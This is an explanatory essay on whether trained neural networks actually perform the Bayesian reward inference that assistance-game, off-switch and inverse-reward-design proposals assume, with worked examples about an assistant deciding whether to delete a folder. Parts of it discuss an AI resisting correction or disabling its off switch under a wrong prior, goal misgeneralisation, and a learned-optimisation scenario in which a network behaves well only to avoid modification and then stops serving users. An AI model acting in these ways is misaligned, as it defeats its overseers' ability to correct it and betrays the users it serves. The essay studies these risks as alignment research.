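# Do trained neural policies perform the Bayesian reward inference that alignment designs assume?

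## What would an agent that infers its own reward do?

Bayesian reward inference is a way of inferring what a person wants from their actions. A program starts with a set of hypotheses about the person's goals, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities with every action it observes. Several proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) rely on this method. In these designs, the machine's only goal is to serve a person's objective, but it doesn't know exactly what that objective is. This uncertainty gives it a reason to observe the person, ask before doing anything drastic, and accept correction.

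The AI systems people build are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on many examples or trial runs. Nobody programs a Bayesian calculation into them. Such a network might ask questions and hold back at the right moments because it internally tracks the possible goals and their probabilities, or because it learned a habit of asking in the kinds of situation where asking worked well during training. The two kinds of network can behave alike as long as situations resemble those in training. Telling them apart requires knowing what the inference consists of and which behaviour it is supposed to explain.

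### From behaviour to a reward posterior

A reward function gives each possible outcome a number, higher where the outcome is better. The letter θ (theta) stands for the reward parameters, the unknown quantities that fix what the user wants, and each value of θ is one hypothesis about the reward. A prior P(θ) states how probable each hypothesis is before any evidence comes in. A likelihood P(D | θ) states how probable the observed behaviour D would be if θ were true. Bayes' rule combines the two:

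P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′) · P(θ′)

The left-hand side is the reward posterior, the probability distribution over θ given the evidence so far. The denominator sums over all hypotheses θ′ so that the probabilities add up to one. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the person does, so the prior's support, the set of hypotheses with non-zero probability, limits what the agent can come to believe.

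The likelihood is a model of how the person chooses actions. A common model assumes that she is roughly rational and picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value is what the action is worth under θ. At β = 0 she acts at random, so her behaviour gives no evidence about θ. When β is large, she almost always picks the best action.

To choose between options, the agent calculates the expected utility of each one by averaging its reward under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior probabilities. It can also calculate the value of information, which is the gain in expected reward from learning something before acting. This gain is never negative if the agent is free to ignore what it learns, but it may be smaller than the reward the agent gives up to find out.

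### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models such an agent assisting a person. The model, the basic form of what researchers now call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and θ. At the start, θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees its value. Each player then sees the state and the other's actions, and the best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. The title refers to an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward of a demonstrator who acts as if unobserved. A robot that naively applied the older technique to someone's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself,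 whereas the assistant in the game is supposed to make coffee for the person.

Two cooperating players with private information usually face a very hard planning problem, because each may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In this game, θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. There is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's moves depend only on the current state of the world and its belief about θ.

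The reason is easiest to see from the assistant's side if the human's policy stays fixed, meaning that the probability π(h | s, θ) of each human action h in each state s is known for every θ. The human then becomes a source of evidence with known statistics. When the assistant sees h, it multiplies its belief b(θ) by π(h | s, θ) and rescales. By averaging over b it can also forecast the human's next action, and so how its own belief is likely to move. Nothing else in the history bears on what will happen or on what it will be worth. The physical state and the reward posterior together therefore form a belief state, a summary of the history that suffices for optimal action. If the human's own action is left out of the reward for brevity, the best policy solves

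V(s, b) = max over a of [ Σ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ) + γ · E V(s′, b′) ]

where a is the assistant's action, V is the value of a belief state, γ discounts the future and E averages over what may happen next. The second term includes whatever the assistant gains from a sharper belief later on, so the equation weighs questions and waiting in the same currency as everything else. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training assistants at scale, calls this single-agent problem an assistance POMDP.

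A toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrates how such an agent uses its belief about the reward. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples then has a uniform posterior between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It makes 90 staples, because their expected worth is 75, against 50 for the mixed batch. Since the robot will learn nothing more, it would make the same choice if it knew that θ was 1/6, regardless of the posterior's spread. Uncertainty about the reward changes behaviour only when the agent may receive further evidence or chooses by some rule other than maximising expected reward.

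The human also benefits when the robot infers the reward correctly, so she may choose actions that teach it. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone makes two staples. In the optimal pair of strategies, she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. The robot interprets this choice correctly and makes a mixed batch worth 50, instead of 90 staples worth 45.9. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve such games with exponentially less computation and without assuming a perfectly rational human. They saw the same teaching behaviour in larger problems.

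### What reward uncertainty is supposed to buy

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the reward function that an engineer has written down. They treat the written function as a proxy that the engineer chose because it led to good behaviour in the world she had in mind. The likelihood of a proxy therefore grows with the true reward that a robot following it would collect in that training world. In their test environment, Lavaland, the engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target over dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior remains uncertain about that weight. When lava turns up later, a robot that takes the proxy literally may drive through it, while a robot that plans against the worst of several reward functions sampled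 from the posterior avoids it. This caution comes as much from the planning rule as from the inference. In the appendix, they warn that maximising expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". The same rule would also make the robot avoid an unforeseen pot of gold. The argument also assumes that the robot knows the training world, that the engineer is a nearly optimal designer, that rewards are linear in the features, and that the prior's support includes something close to the true reward.

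*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models whether a robot will let a human correct it. The robot can carry out an action whose utility U for the human is unknown, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of the better of the other two options, and is strictly more if the robot's belief gives some probability both to U > 0 and to U < 0. The robot therefore has no incentive to disable the switch. The paper points out that the same reasoning is used in the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

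The result depends on the human being good at deciding. If the human pressed the switch at random, independently of U, waiting would never beat the better of acting and shutting down. If the human makes mistakes, the incentive to wait depends on the balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's error, and a robot that is fairly sure of itself will override a poor judge. In the paper's own example, a self-driving car with a toddler on board should not offer its passenger an off switch. The paper also acknowledges that the switch is the robot's only source of information in the model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates Carey's more serious objection that an agent with a wrong prior over the human's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent this.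 Making the robot doubt everything is not a good safeguard, because in the off-switch model the robot is most useful when its uncertainty equals that of the correct posterior, and the loss from excessive doubt grows with the number of options.

### Asking or acting, with numbers

Suppose an assistant is helping a user tidy a disk and considers deleting a folder. Under hypothesis A, she wants the folder gone, and deleting it gives a reward of +10. Under hypothesis B, she still needs it, and deleting it gives a reward of −20. The assistant can also do nothing, for a reward of 0, or ask her, which subtracts 1 from its reward and reveals which hypothesis is true.

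If A has probability p, acting has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Asking has an expected value of 10p − 1, because the assistant then deletes the folder only under A and loses 1 by asking either way. Asking is better than acting when p is below 0.95 and better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1.

The prior is p = 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Before deciding, the assistant may have seen the user sort some related files one by one. She discards each file with probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, independently of the others, so each discarded file multiplies the odds of A by three. Each file she keeps divides the odds by seven, because she keeps a file with probability 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B.

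| Files seen | P(A) | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 0 | Ask |
| One discarded | 0.923 | 7.69 | 8.23 | 0 | Ask |
| Two discarded | 0.973 | 9.19 | 8.73 | 0 | Act |
| One kept | 0.364 | −9.09 | 2.64 | 0 | Ask |
| Two kept | 0.075 | −17.74 | −0.25 | 0 | Do nothing |

In the first three rows, the answer to a question is worth 20(1 − p), the loss of 20 it prevents if B is true multiplied by the probability of B. This value is 4 with no files seen, 1.54 after one discarded file and 0.54 after two. The assistant stops asking after the second file because 0.54 is less than the penalty of 1 for asking. It is still not certain, and about one time in 37 it will delete a folder that the user needed.

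Without the fee, this is an off-switch game, and the 4 in the opening position is the incentive to wait that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive. The game also covers the toddler case if the user gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability. At p = 0.8, a free question is then still better than acting as long as fewer than one answer in three is wrong. At p = 0.973, fewer than one in 19 can be wrong.

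The table assumes that the assistant must choose immediately. If it could watch one more file without penalty after the first discarded one, watching would be worth 8.62, more than the 8.23 from asking immediately, because the next file will probably make the question unnecessary. The equation for belief states includes this advantage because it accounts for what the assistant will believe later, unlike a rule that compares only the three immediate options.

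### What a trained policy is

Nothing so far explains how to build such an agent. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He presumed that anyone who built one into a system would use some form of Bayesian inference to track uncertainty about objectives, and some way of optimising a policy. He thought the inference methods of the time were not good enough for systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

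For small problems, one can write the program directly. It stores a prior, a likelihood and a table of payoffs, and computes the numbers above. A trained policy is instead a neural network that maps a history of observations to actions, using adjustable numbers called weights that are set by training rather than by design. In an assistance problem, a simulator might draw a hidden θ from a task distribution, let a simulated user with that θ behave, show the behaviour to the network, let the network act, and score the outcome with the true reward. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights to favour actions that scored well. Over millions of rounds, the task distribution serves as a prior and the simulated user serves as a likelihood, although the network receives neither as a formula.

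*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes recurrent networks trained to assist simulated people who are still learning which options give the most reward. These networks carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as memory, and their final layer turns the numbers into a probability for each action. Assistants trained with the correct model of the human lowered the losses of most of these learners, but assistants trained on the assumption that the human is nearly optimal could leave them worse off than with no assistance. A poor model of the human therefore harms the results much as a wrong likelihood would in Bayes' rule, even though the code never explicitly applies the rule.

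The difference between the program and the network shows when a quantity changes. In the disk example, asking beats acting while p is below 1 − c/20, where c is the penalty for asking a question. If c is 3, the explicit program acts after a single discarded file. If c is 0.5, it still asks after two. If the harm of a wrong deletion rises from 20 to 100, the program needs three discarded files before it acts. A network trained only with the original numbers could score perfectly on runs of discarded files by following the rule "ask after one, act after two", which doesn't take the penalty or the harm into account. It could also have learned to represent something like p and weigh it against the stakes. Both networks would earn the same score in training, and a learned program, unlike a designed one, has no specification that shows which of the two it is.

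### Explicit posteriors in the theory of 2026

An assistant can sometimes help well without computing a posterior. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game repeated over many rounds. In each round the human sees a preference, which may be new, and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant runs a separate learning routine for each possible human action and tracks which response has produced the most reward. If the human also follows the right algorithm, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. The assistant needs to know only its own actions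 and the rewards it receives, but this is much more information than the robot of 2016 had, because that robot's strategy could depend only on states and actions. The guarantee covers only accumulated reward, so it does not ensure that the assistant will ask or defer when the stakes are high.

Other designs from the same year compute the posterior explicitly. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot computes a posterior over reward weights from demonstrations, then asks about the weights that the demonstrations left uncertain. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) starts with equal probabilities for all goals and updates them by Bayes' rule after every human action.

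*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) also has its robot maintain a Bayesian posterior over the human's goals, and shows how much can depend on the likelihood. In its example, a human and a robot finish a small structure of blocks, with one block left for each to place. Under the first goal, both blocks belong at the side. Under the second, one belongs at the side and one on top. The human has the first goal and puts her block at the side. A robot with the usual likelihood, which assumes that she acts as if alone, gives this move probability 1 under the first goal and 1/2 under the second. Its posterior for the first goal is then 2b/(1 + b), where b is its prior. If b = 0.2, the posterior is only 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong structure. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have taken it as proof of the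 second goal. Whenever b is below one third, she has no move that gets her structure built, however rational the robot believes her to be.

Their remedy keeps Bayes' rule but changes the likelihood. The robot now assumes that the human chooses her move with its response in mind. If she had the second goal, she would do better to put her block on top, where the robot cannot misread it, so a block at the side points to the first goal. As the human approaches full rationality, the posterior for that goal approaches 1 for any prior above zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this reasoning pragmatic-pedagogic, because the human teaches and the robot interprets her moves as teaching. They prove it is optimal for games in which every goal has a distinguishing move that the human can make at no loss. Earlier alignment researchers had questioned whether such a robot is worth having, since it may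 be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether the user means to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that even when the robot's model of the user is inaccurate, it responds more readily to what she does and so leaves her more control over the outcome.

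## Why might a trained network not do what the design says?

The proofs about assistance games apply to an agent that computes a reward posterior and acts on it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked on assistance games, thinks highly of the framework but doubts that it will make AI safe if the AI is built by scaling up deep learning. His objection is about how training produces these systems, not about the mathematics.

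### Many programs fit the same training

Shah describes training as a search over programs. Each setting of a network's weights is a different program, and the optimisation procedure looks for one that scores well. The finished system's intelligence lies in the program this search finds, so for the system to be safe in the way the design intends, that program must itself keep track of what the human might want and narrow the possibilities by observing her. But developers only constrain the program's behaviour on the training inputs, and many programs behave alike on those inputs, including some that don't reason about the human's reward.

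The argument that an assistance-game agent will be robust combines a theorem with an assumption. The theorem says that an agent that maximises expected reward under its posterior gains by asking or waiting whenever the value of the answer exceeds the reward lost in getting it. The assumption is that the deployed system is such an agent in every situation it meets. If it is, an unfamiliar situation changes only the probabilities and stakes in its calculation. Shah challenges this assumption. Training supports only the weaker claim that the system acts roughly as such an agent would on inputs like the training inputs, and we can't infer from this how it will act on other inputs.

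Shah grants that an optimal policy for an assistance game must behave as if it were Bayesian. Its actions must be consistent with a belief about the reward that the agent cannot expect to shift in a chosen direction. But this holds inside the game. If the real world differs from the game, he says, the policy's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data but behave differently on test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some functions more readily than others, and on chance, such as the random starting weights. This ambiguity remains even when the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded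 only for collecting a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, because the two nearly always went together in training. An assistant scored on the true θ could likewise learn to pursue something that merely accompanies high scores in training.

There is good evidence that such ambiguity is common. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained copies of the same systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The copies did about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular property. This suggests that the training data left more than one rule open, because copies that had all learned the same wrong rule should have failed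 in the same way. The experiments tested predictors rather than assistants, so they make Shah's premise plausible for reward inference but don't test it there.

In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, it could learn the order by following a bot that visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced this expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following and incurring penalties, although it could observe its past rewards. We would expect an agent that treated the penalties as evidence about the order to stop following and explore. But the failure does not prove that the agent made no inference. If training never included a misleading bot, a Bayesian agent whose prior matched that experience would assign zero probability to a bot being misleading, and penalties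 could not raise that probability.

### Where the imitator and the Bayesian agent part

In the disk-tidying example, an imitator that learned the rule "ask after one discarded file, act after two" matches the Bayesian agent on every run of discarded files, as long as the numbers stay the same. The table shows what happens after two discarded files if one number changes. P(A) is again the probability that the user wants the folder gone.

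| Setting | P(A) | Bayesian agent acts above | Value of acting | Value of asking | Bayesian agent | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.973 | 0.950 | 9.19 | 8.73 | Acts | Acts |
| Wrong deletion costs 200 instead of 20 | 0.973 | 0.995 | 4.32 | 8.73 | Asks | Acts |
| Each discarded file multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 7.00 | 8.00 | Asks | Acts |

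When a wrong deletion carries a penalty of 200, the evidence is as strong as before, but the threshold rises from 1 − 1/20 to 1 − 1/200, so a one-in-37 chance of error is too high. In the last row, the stakes are the original ones but the evidence is weaker, as it might be with a user who discards files freely, with probability 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B. Two discarded files then raise the odds only from 4 to 9, and the imitator deletes a folder she needs one time in ten. In both altered settings, the Bayesian agent would wait for four discarded files before deleting without asking.

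The explicit program asks when the harm is 200 because someone has entered 200 in its table of payoffs. A network can respond to the higher stakes only if its input reveals them, for example through a label marking the folder as the only copy of a thesis, so a fair comparison must include such a cue. Even then, if the network acted too early, that would not show that it lacks a posterior. It might track P(A) perfectly and compare it with a fixed threshold of 0.95 that it learned in training.

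A change in the user's habits is even harder to interpret. An explicit program that kept the old likelihood would compute 0.973 and delete the folder, just as the imitator does. To get 0.90, the program would need either the new likelihood, or a prior over kinds of user together with enough of this user's behaviour to tell which kind she is. The imitator's error is therefore evidence that it is not performing inference only if the history contains the information a Bayesian agent would have used.

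Networks do sometimes pick up rules of this type. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. When Gopher was then given sums with no unknowns, it still asked a needless question, "What's 6?" Its weights did not change during the experiment, so the rule came from how it processed the examples in its prompt. In the disk example, the same kind of rule causes the network to skip a question it should ask.

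A developer could respond by varying the stakes and the users in training, which can work. In another experiment from the same paper, agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced stretches without monsters, and behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200. More varied training eliminated the shortcut that the researchers knew about. It would also eliminate the rule "act after two", but a developer can only add variations they have thought of.

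### Exact beliefs in the proof, learned ones in the program

A policy can fail to compute the posterior even if it isn't an unstructured trained network. Planning over beliefs still takes too much computation to do at run time, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note, despite the exponential reduction that Malik and colleagues found. Researchers who start from the Bayesian model therefore often replace the belief with something easier to compute.

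Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) do this openly in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*. Meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a little experience. The hidden quantity is the task, which may determine the reward, the physics and the safety limits. There is no human whose wishes the agent must infer, but the structure otherwise matches that of an assistance POMDP. The agent acts on an "information state", which consists of the physical state and a posterior over tasks.

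The paper defines an action's safety value as the probability, given the current belief, that the agent never breaks a safety limit after taking the action. It proves that the best achievable safety value satisfies a recursive equation. In a safe state, an action's value is the best value at the next physical state and updated belief, averaged over what the agent may observe next. The paper also proves that a discounted version of the equation has a unique solution, and that for any fixed policy the discounted value approaches the original as the discount factor approaches 1.

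All of this assumes the exact posterior, but the program instead uses a network called an encoder, which reads the history and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over a latent variable ξ (xi), a list of numbers with no preset meaning. Training adjusts the encoder so that ξ helps other networks estimate future reward and safety, with a penalty for straying far from a standard distribution. The training objective does not compare the encoder's output with the true posterior.

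The program also departs from the equation in how it learns the safety value. In the proof, the belief changes with each observation, but the training target uses the same ξ before and after the step, so it leaves out what the agent would have learned in between. When it acts, the program draws a single ξ at each step and passes it to the policy. If each ξ stood for one task, the policy would act as though that task were certain. Such an assistant would have no reason to ask about the folder, because asking is never the best choice when it is sure of A or sure of B. The latent variable might encode uncertainty less directly, but the objective does not explicitly require it to.

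Li and colleagues give no bound on how much the encoder's errors can change the safety value. Their theorems therefore cover only an agent with exact beliefs, and the evidence for the trained agent comes from experiments. They tested it with three random seeds on a simulated robot that had to run forwards or backwards in one environment and match an unknown target speed in the other. The trained agent almost never broke the speed limit, while a standard method without a safety mechanism often did, and a version with a penalty for unsafe behaviour fell in between. The test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

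The experiments are also a weak test of the idea that safety depends on belief. Within each environment, the speed limit was the same for every task, and the tasks differed only in their reward. A robot could therefore stay below the limit without knowing which task it had. It did need to identify the task to earn a high reward, and the results suggest that it identified it. They do not show whether uncertainty about what was dangerous would make the robot hold back.

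### Learned optimisation

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) develop a more general form of the worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A system's behaviour may not reveal whether it does this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but only because a person optimised its shape. Similarly, training may have tuned a network to ask exactly the right questions without the network calculating what an answer is worth.

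On this view, the rule "ask after one, act after two" is the result of a Bayesian calculation that training has carried out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when such pre-computation pays. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can apply a total amount P of optimisation, measured by how often it can halve the space of policies. Giving the network the ability to do an amount x of optimisation for itself uses up f(x) of this total. Each situation then benefits from

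(P − f(x))/N + x

When there are few kinds of situation, it is often better to use P for ready-made rules. As N grows, the first term shrinks and computing at run time becomes more worthwhile. This is a toy model, but it fits the disk example. If training contains only a handful of histories and one set of payoffs, a lookup rule needs few resources and performs as well as computing the answer at run time.

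If a network optimises for something, its objective may differ from the one used in training, because training selects networks by their output. In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. A network that aims to press the button behaves identically to one that aims to light the lamp. This problem also affects corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let its programmers correct it. Even if a developer found an objective that would make a direct maximiser corrigible, a network trained on that objective might pursue a different one and not be corrigible.

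Finding a reward posterior inside a network would therefore not be enough to show that the network does what the design says. Hubinger and colleagues describe networks that learn the training objective but pursue it only to avoid being modified, while keeping a different objective. Such a network could infer the user's wishes accurately and behave well throughout training, then stop serving them once it no longer risked modification. The analysis is theoretical, and in 2019 they thought that no existing system posed this danger. The disk example requires much less, because the imitator needs only a rule that fits the training data and no hidden objective.

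### How much the objection proves

A network that asks and defers in all the right situations serves the user just as well without holding a posterior. Shah and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, without requiring an internal goal. But it is hard to know how a network will behave in situations nobody has tested, and it can perform well on average while behaving badly in rare ones. Suppose one training episode in 10,000 ends with two discarded files and a folder whose wrongful deletion carries a penalty of 200. The imitator scores 4.41 less than the Bayesian agent there, which lowers its overall average by less than 0.0005. Knowing that a network performs the Bayesian calculation would give us a reason to expect good behaviour in such situations, which a good average does not.

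Another reply is that deep reinforcement learning can solve assistance games. Shah himself made this reply in a later comment, which separates the question of what an AI system should do from how to make it do that. Assistance games address the first question and deep learning addresses the second, so the two are compatible. He and several colleagues have applied deep reinforcement learning to such games. *AssistanceZero* reports tractable solutions to complex assistance games and proposes the approach as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers.

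Shah points out that an actor trained with a fixed estimator of the reward can learn to push the estimate towards rewards that are easy to earn. Training on the assistance game as a whole removes this incentive, because θ is fixed from the start and the score depends on its true value. But training finds a policy that scores well over the sampled games. This counters the objection that the framework is irrelevant to deep learning, but a good score doesn't show which program the network runs to achieve it. Shah considers it more pressing to make systems do what they should, and describes himself as mildly against further work on assistance games.

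Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original paper on assistance games, makes an argument that might support genuine inference. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he reasons that a system trained to imitate a goal-driven one will probably come to contain something like the mechanism that produced the data, because that is the simplest explanation of the data. By the same logic, a network trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant might end up computing a posterior. The strength of this argument depends on whether the full calculation is simpler than a rule that fits the examples, and in the disk example it isn't. Russell uses the argument to warn that language models will acquire human goals and pursue them on their own behalf. He also doesn't expect trained networks to inherit the design's guarantees. In *Safe AI* (2023), he considers black-box systems unlikely to offer the assurance that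 people require, and calls for "well-founded AI" instead.

Assistance games may also have been useful without anyone implementing them. Shah credits Russell's research centre at Berkeley with much of the early work behind RLHF, which helped move the field away from fixed, hand-written reward functions. He also thinks the framework correctly predicted the form of today's chatbots, which respond to a user's requests rather than pursue a fixed task. But he doubts that research on assistance games did much to lead to them.

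## Does training push a network towards Bayesian inference?

Meta-training can push a network towards Bayesian inference. The network practises on many tasks drawn from a task distribution, with a memory that lasts for the length of each task, and learns to adapt to a new task without changing its weights. The best possible score then belongs to a Bayesian agent that uses the task distribution as its prior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for both forecasting and acting. This argument is the strongest theoretical reason to expect trained networks to do what the alignment designs describe.

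### Why the best forecaster is Bayesian

Suppose we train a network to predict the next item in a sequence. For each training sequence, a program draws a hidden θ from the task distribution P(θ) and uses θ to generate the sequence. In an assistance problem, θ would be the reward parameters and the items would be the user's actions. At each step, the network takes the history h and assigns a probability q(x | h) to every possible next item x. The log-loss on the item x that actually comes next is −log q(x | h), which is small if the network gave x a high probability.

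Now take all the training sequences that begin with the same history h. Some values of θ produce h more often than others, so among these sequences each θ occurs in proportion to P(θ) · P(h | θ), the numerator of Bayes' rule. Their hidden values therefore follow the posterior P(θ | h), although nobody has computed it. The next item follows the posterior predictive, the forecast averaged over hypotheses weighted by their posterior probability:

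p(x | h) = Σ P(θ | h) · P(x | θ, h)

where the sum runs over θ. The network's expected loss after h, also known as the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x | h) · log q(x | h) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) is the loss that even the best forecaster incurs, and the network cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), is the extra loss from forecasting q when the truth is p. Because ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1, the divergence is never negative and is zero only if q = p. The network with the lowest expected loss must therefore output the posterior predictive after every history that occurs in training.

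For example, let θ be a coin's probability of landing heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The five possible counts of heads in four tosses are then equally likely, so about 6,000 out of 30,000 sequences have three heads in the first four tosses. The fifth toss is also heads in about 4,000 of those, so the best forecast is 2/3, lower than the observed frequency of 3/4. In general, the best forecast is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). A network that forecast 3/4 would have an average loss of 0.943 bits on the fifth toss, compared with 0.918 for one that forecast 2/3. The difference of 0.025 bits is the KL divergence between the two forecasts, which is zero only if the network forecasts 2/3.

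In their review *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) call such a network an amortised Bayesian predictor. Most of the computation for inference is done during training, so the trained network can answer in a single pass. They also explain why the network adapts so quickly. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, a Bayesian forecaster's total expected loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a type of user with a prior probability of 1/8, the excess is at most 3 bits, however long the history. They argue that large language models, which train on log-loss over very varied text, are best understood in the same way.

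### From forecasts to rewards

An assistant has to act as well as forecast. Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to agents with memory that maximise reward over a task distribution. Such an agent chooses actions from the history alone, because it cannot see θ. Its actions therefore add no evidence about θ to that history, and only the world's responses change the posterior. After every history it reaches, a reward-maximising agent must choose an action with the highest expected value under this posterior, as in the equation for belief states.

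This applies directly to an assistance game if the human's policy stays fixed. *AssistanceZero* defines the best response to a fixed human policy as the assistant policy with the highest expected reward. The reward parameters θ can be as complex as the set of tests that a piece of code should pass. Training a network with memory on this game meta-trains it on an assistance POMDP. The best-scoring network asks, waits and acts exactly when an agent with the correct reward posterior would, without anyone having to program the posterior or reward the network for asking.

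The training score has to be the reward, though. Suppose the disk-tidying assistant learned from recordings of an expert who already knew what the user wanted. The expert deletes the folder under hypothesis A, leaves it alone under B, and never asks. At P(A) = 0.8, the forecast with the lowest log-loss is that the expert deletes with probability 0.8. This forecast is perfectly Bayesian, but an assistant that sampled its actions from it would earn 3.2 on average, compared with 4 from always deleting and 7 from asking.

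The next step can be worse if there is a second folder that the user wants to keep or discard along with the first. In the recordings, every deletion happened under A, so once the assistant has deleted the first folder, it predicts with certainty that the expert would delete the second. But the first deletion came from the assistant's own random draw, so it carries no information about the user. Genewein and colleagues call this error a causal delusion. They argue that avoiding it requires training in which the model can observe the consequences of its own interventions, as it does when it plays an assistance game.

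### When the argument holds

The network needs enough weights and memory to express the Bayesian solution. An assistant that remembered only the latest file could not tell one discarded file from two, so it would have to ask in both cases or act in both, although the best choice differs. Architecture matters too. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) summarises experiments in which small transformers, networks that can look back at every earlier item, matched the entropy of the exact posterior to within about 0.001 bits. Multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, failed badly with the same capacity.

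Training must also find the best solution, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". Genewein and colleagues attribute the network's remaining KL divergence from the exact predictor, which they call the amortisation gap, to limited capacity, limited training data and imperfect optimisation. A network with a small average gap can still make a large error on a rare history, as can one with a good average reward.

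Reward training can also get stuck before the assistant learns to use questions. In the disk example, an assistant that always deletes the folder earns 4, and one that asks but deletes it whatever the answer earns 3. Asking earns more than always deleting only if the assistant obeys a "no" more than a quarter of the time, and it can learn to obey a "no" only if it asks. Training that follows the local slope of the reward may therefore stop the assistant from asking before it has learned to use the answers, and settle on a policy much worse than the Bayesian one.

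Even perfect training constrains a network's predictions only on histories that occur in training, because all others have zero weight in the loss. A network trained on sequences of 20 tosses could satisfy the theorem and still make arbitrary forecasts for the twenty-first. In one test that Genewein and colleagues review, networks trained on sequences of 256 steps were tested on sequences of 1,024. The exact Bayesian algorithm handled them perfectly, recurrent networks got somewhat worse, and transformers failed badly. The transformers in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) did better on other tasks, with errors that grew smoothly beyond the training length. An assistant also influences which histories it sees. Once it stops asking questions, it no longer receives answers, so training no longer corrects how it would use them. The same problem arises for reward hypotheses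 that were never sampled in training.

The remaining condition is that the simulated human must behave like the real one. The best-scoring network uses the simulated user's likelihood, so if real users behave differently, better training brings it closer to a wrong posterior. Even a user model that is accurate at release may become inaccurate as users respond to the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that a human's best strategy in an assistance game generally depends on the robot's belief as well as on her goal. For example, a user who notices that the assistant deletes folders after two discarded files may keep one of the files to prevent this. A kept file then no longer means what it meant in training, and training against a fixed human doesn't teach the network to account for the change.

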